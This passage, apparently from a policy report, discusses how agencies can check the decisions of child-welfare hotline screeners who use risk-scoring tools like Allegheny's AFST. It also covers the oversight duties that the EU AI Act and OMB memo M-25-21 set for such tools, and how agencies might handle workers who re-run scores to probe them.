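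According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the Allegheny agency accepted 18 percent of investigated referrals for services before the AFST's launch and 21 percent afterward. The share it connected to an already open case rose from 19 to 23 percent. The researchers take these increases as a sign that staff were choosing more of the right families to investigate. They may be right, but the figures leave out families whose referrals staff closed without investigating, and accepting a family for services is itself the agency's decision.

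Agencies can fill part of the gap with hospital records and later referrals. Hospital records, like those used in the Colorado trial, cover children whether or not anyone investigated, although much neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Later referrals also cover closed cases, but they depend on a teacher or neighbor noticing something and calling.

An agency could also take a random sample of closed, high-scoring referrals and have a second team review them without knowing the first decision. This would catch careless closures, though the second team would still be judging from the file. Visiting the families would be a better check, but it would mean investigating people whom staff had good reason to leave alone.

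Another possibility is to compare screeners. If referrals reach them more or less at random, and the stricter screeners' extra investigations mostly find children in danger, the more lenient screeners are probably closing too many referrals. In Allegheny, supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, so a comparison there would have to account for how cases were assigned.

### What the law requires

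The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duties on oversight. Three of its articles matter here.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Organizations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and disregard the output | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
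| Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems and rewrote Article 4. Organizations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A single training session like Douglas County's, after which many workers still did not know where the data came from, might well satisfy the new requirement.

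The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Together they cover whether an overseer understands the tool's limits and has the authority to disagree with it. They don't expressly require that the overseer have independent information, enough time for each case or feedback on how decisions turned out.

The December 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, and the August 2028 date to AI in certain regulated products. Annex III includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. It does not name child protection hotlines, so whether a European hotline's tool counts as high-risk would depend on how regulators read that category. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring high-risk tools already in use before the deadline into compliance, unless a tool's design changes significantly before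 then.

Some of the tools in these cases might not legally count as AI. Under the legal definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, an AI system "infers" how to produce its output from the input it receives. A model that learned its weights from past cases probably fits this definition, but a formula whose points officials chose by hand, like the ones for Polish profiles or Wisconsin's foster care payments, may not. The Polish counselors had some of the worst conditions for oversight, and a similar tool today could fall outside the rules meant to improve those conditions.

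The EU AI Act does not apply to county hotlines in the United States. It covers organizations located in the EU, those that put AI into use there, and those elsewhere whose AI output is used there. Allegheny and Douglas counties use their scores locally.

US federal guidance doesn't cover the hotline either. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The National Law Review's list of minimum practices includes testing before use, impact assessments, training and safeguards for human intervention, and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to document these practices and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, although small, short pilots can be exempt. OMB's *Increasing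 Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo on buying language models, still treats the earlier requirements as applying.

M-25-21 avoids one weakness that Green criticizes, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But an agency could still avoid the high-impact label by arguing that a risk score is not a "principal basis" for a decision, only one thing its staff consider, as Allegheny and Douglas counties told their own workers.

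The memo binds federal executive agencies, not counties. It also does not directly bind the states that received federal money in August 2026 to pilot predictive models, though their grant terms could require similar practices. For now, a county hotline's oversight duties have to come from state law, grant conditions or its own policy.

### Whether to punish probing, teach it or collect the results

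No outside rule covers how agencies should treat workers who test their tools, so each agency has to decide. A county that fears gaming may be tempted to treat every unexplained re-run as misconduct. Allegheny's screeners experimented on live referrals, so it is reasonable to worry that one who removes a relative and then gets a phone call might forget to put the person back.

Banning re-runs would be a mistake. A screener who re-runs a score without an absent father learns something relevant to the decision, and the tool offers no other way to learn it. If managers punished re-runs, workers would probably do them less openly or go back to guessing. A better rule would forbid workers from leaving a record they know is false. That would cover the screener who drops an uncle to get below a cutoff and the Wisconsin caseworker who raises a rating without new information, but not a screener who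 tests a score and then restores the file.

Probing a tool also helps train workers, but nobody corrects them when they draw the wrong conclusion from a re-run. A practice version of a tool like the AFST, used with an instructor, would teach the same lessons more reliably.

Agencies have made the least use of probing as a source of error reports. When the supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7, a technician should have examined the change. A useful report would need little more than the referral number and the times of the two runs, because the software could supply the inputs. The technician could then check whether a record had changed or a lookup had failed.

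The county could also have screeners enter their own guess before seeing the score, then look for patterns in where the two differ. A fault that turned records into zeros would likely produce a run of families with long histories and scores lower than screeners guessed. This method might not have exposed the fault in the AFST, because the tool had it from the start and screeners formed their expectations partly from wrong scores. But the fault affected some families far more than others, so the differences might still have stood out.

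Such reports would work only if managers kept them separate from performance reviews and somebody answered them. Allegheny's comment field did not meet the second condition. Screeners would have a reason to report again if someone told them which record had changed, or admitted that nobody knew.
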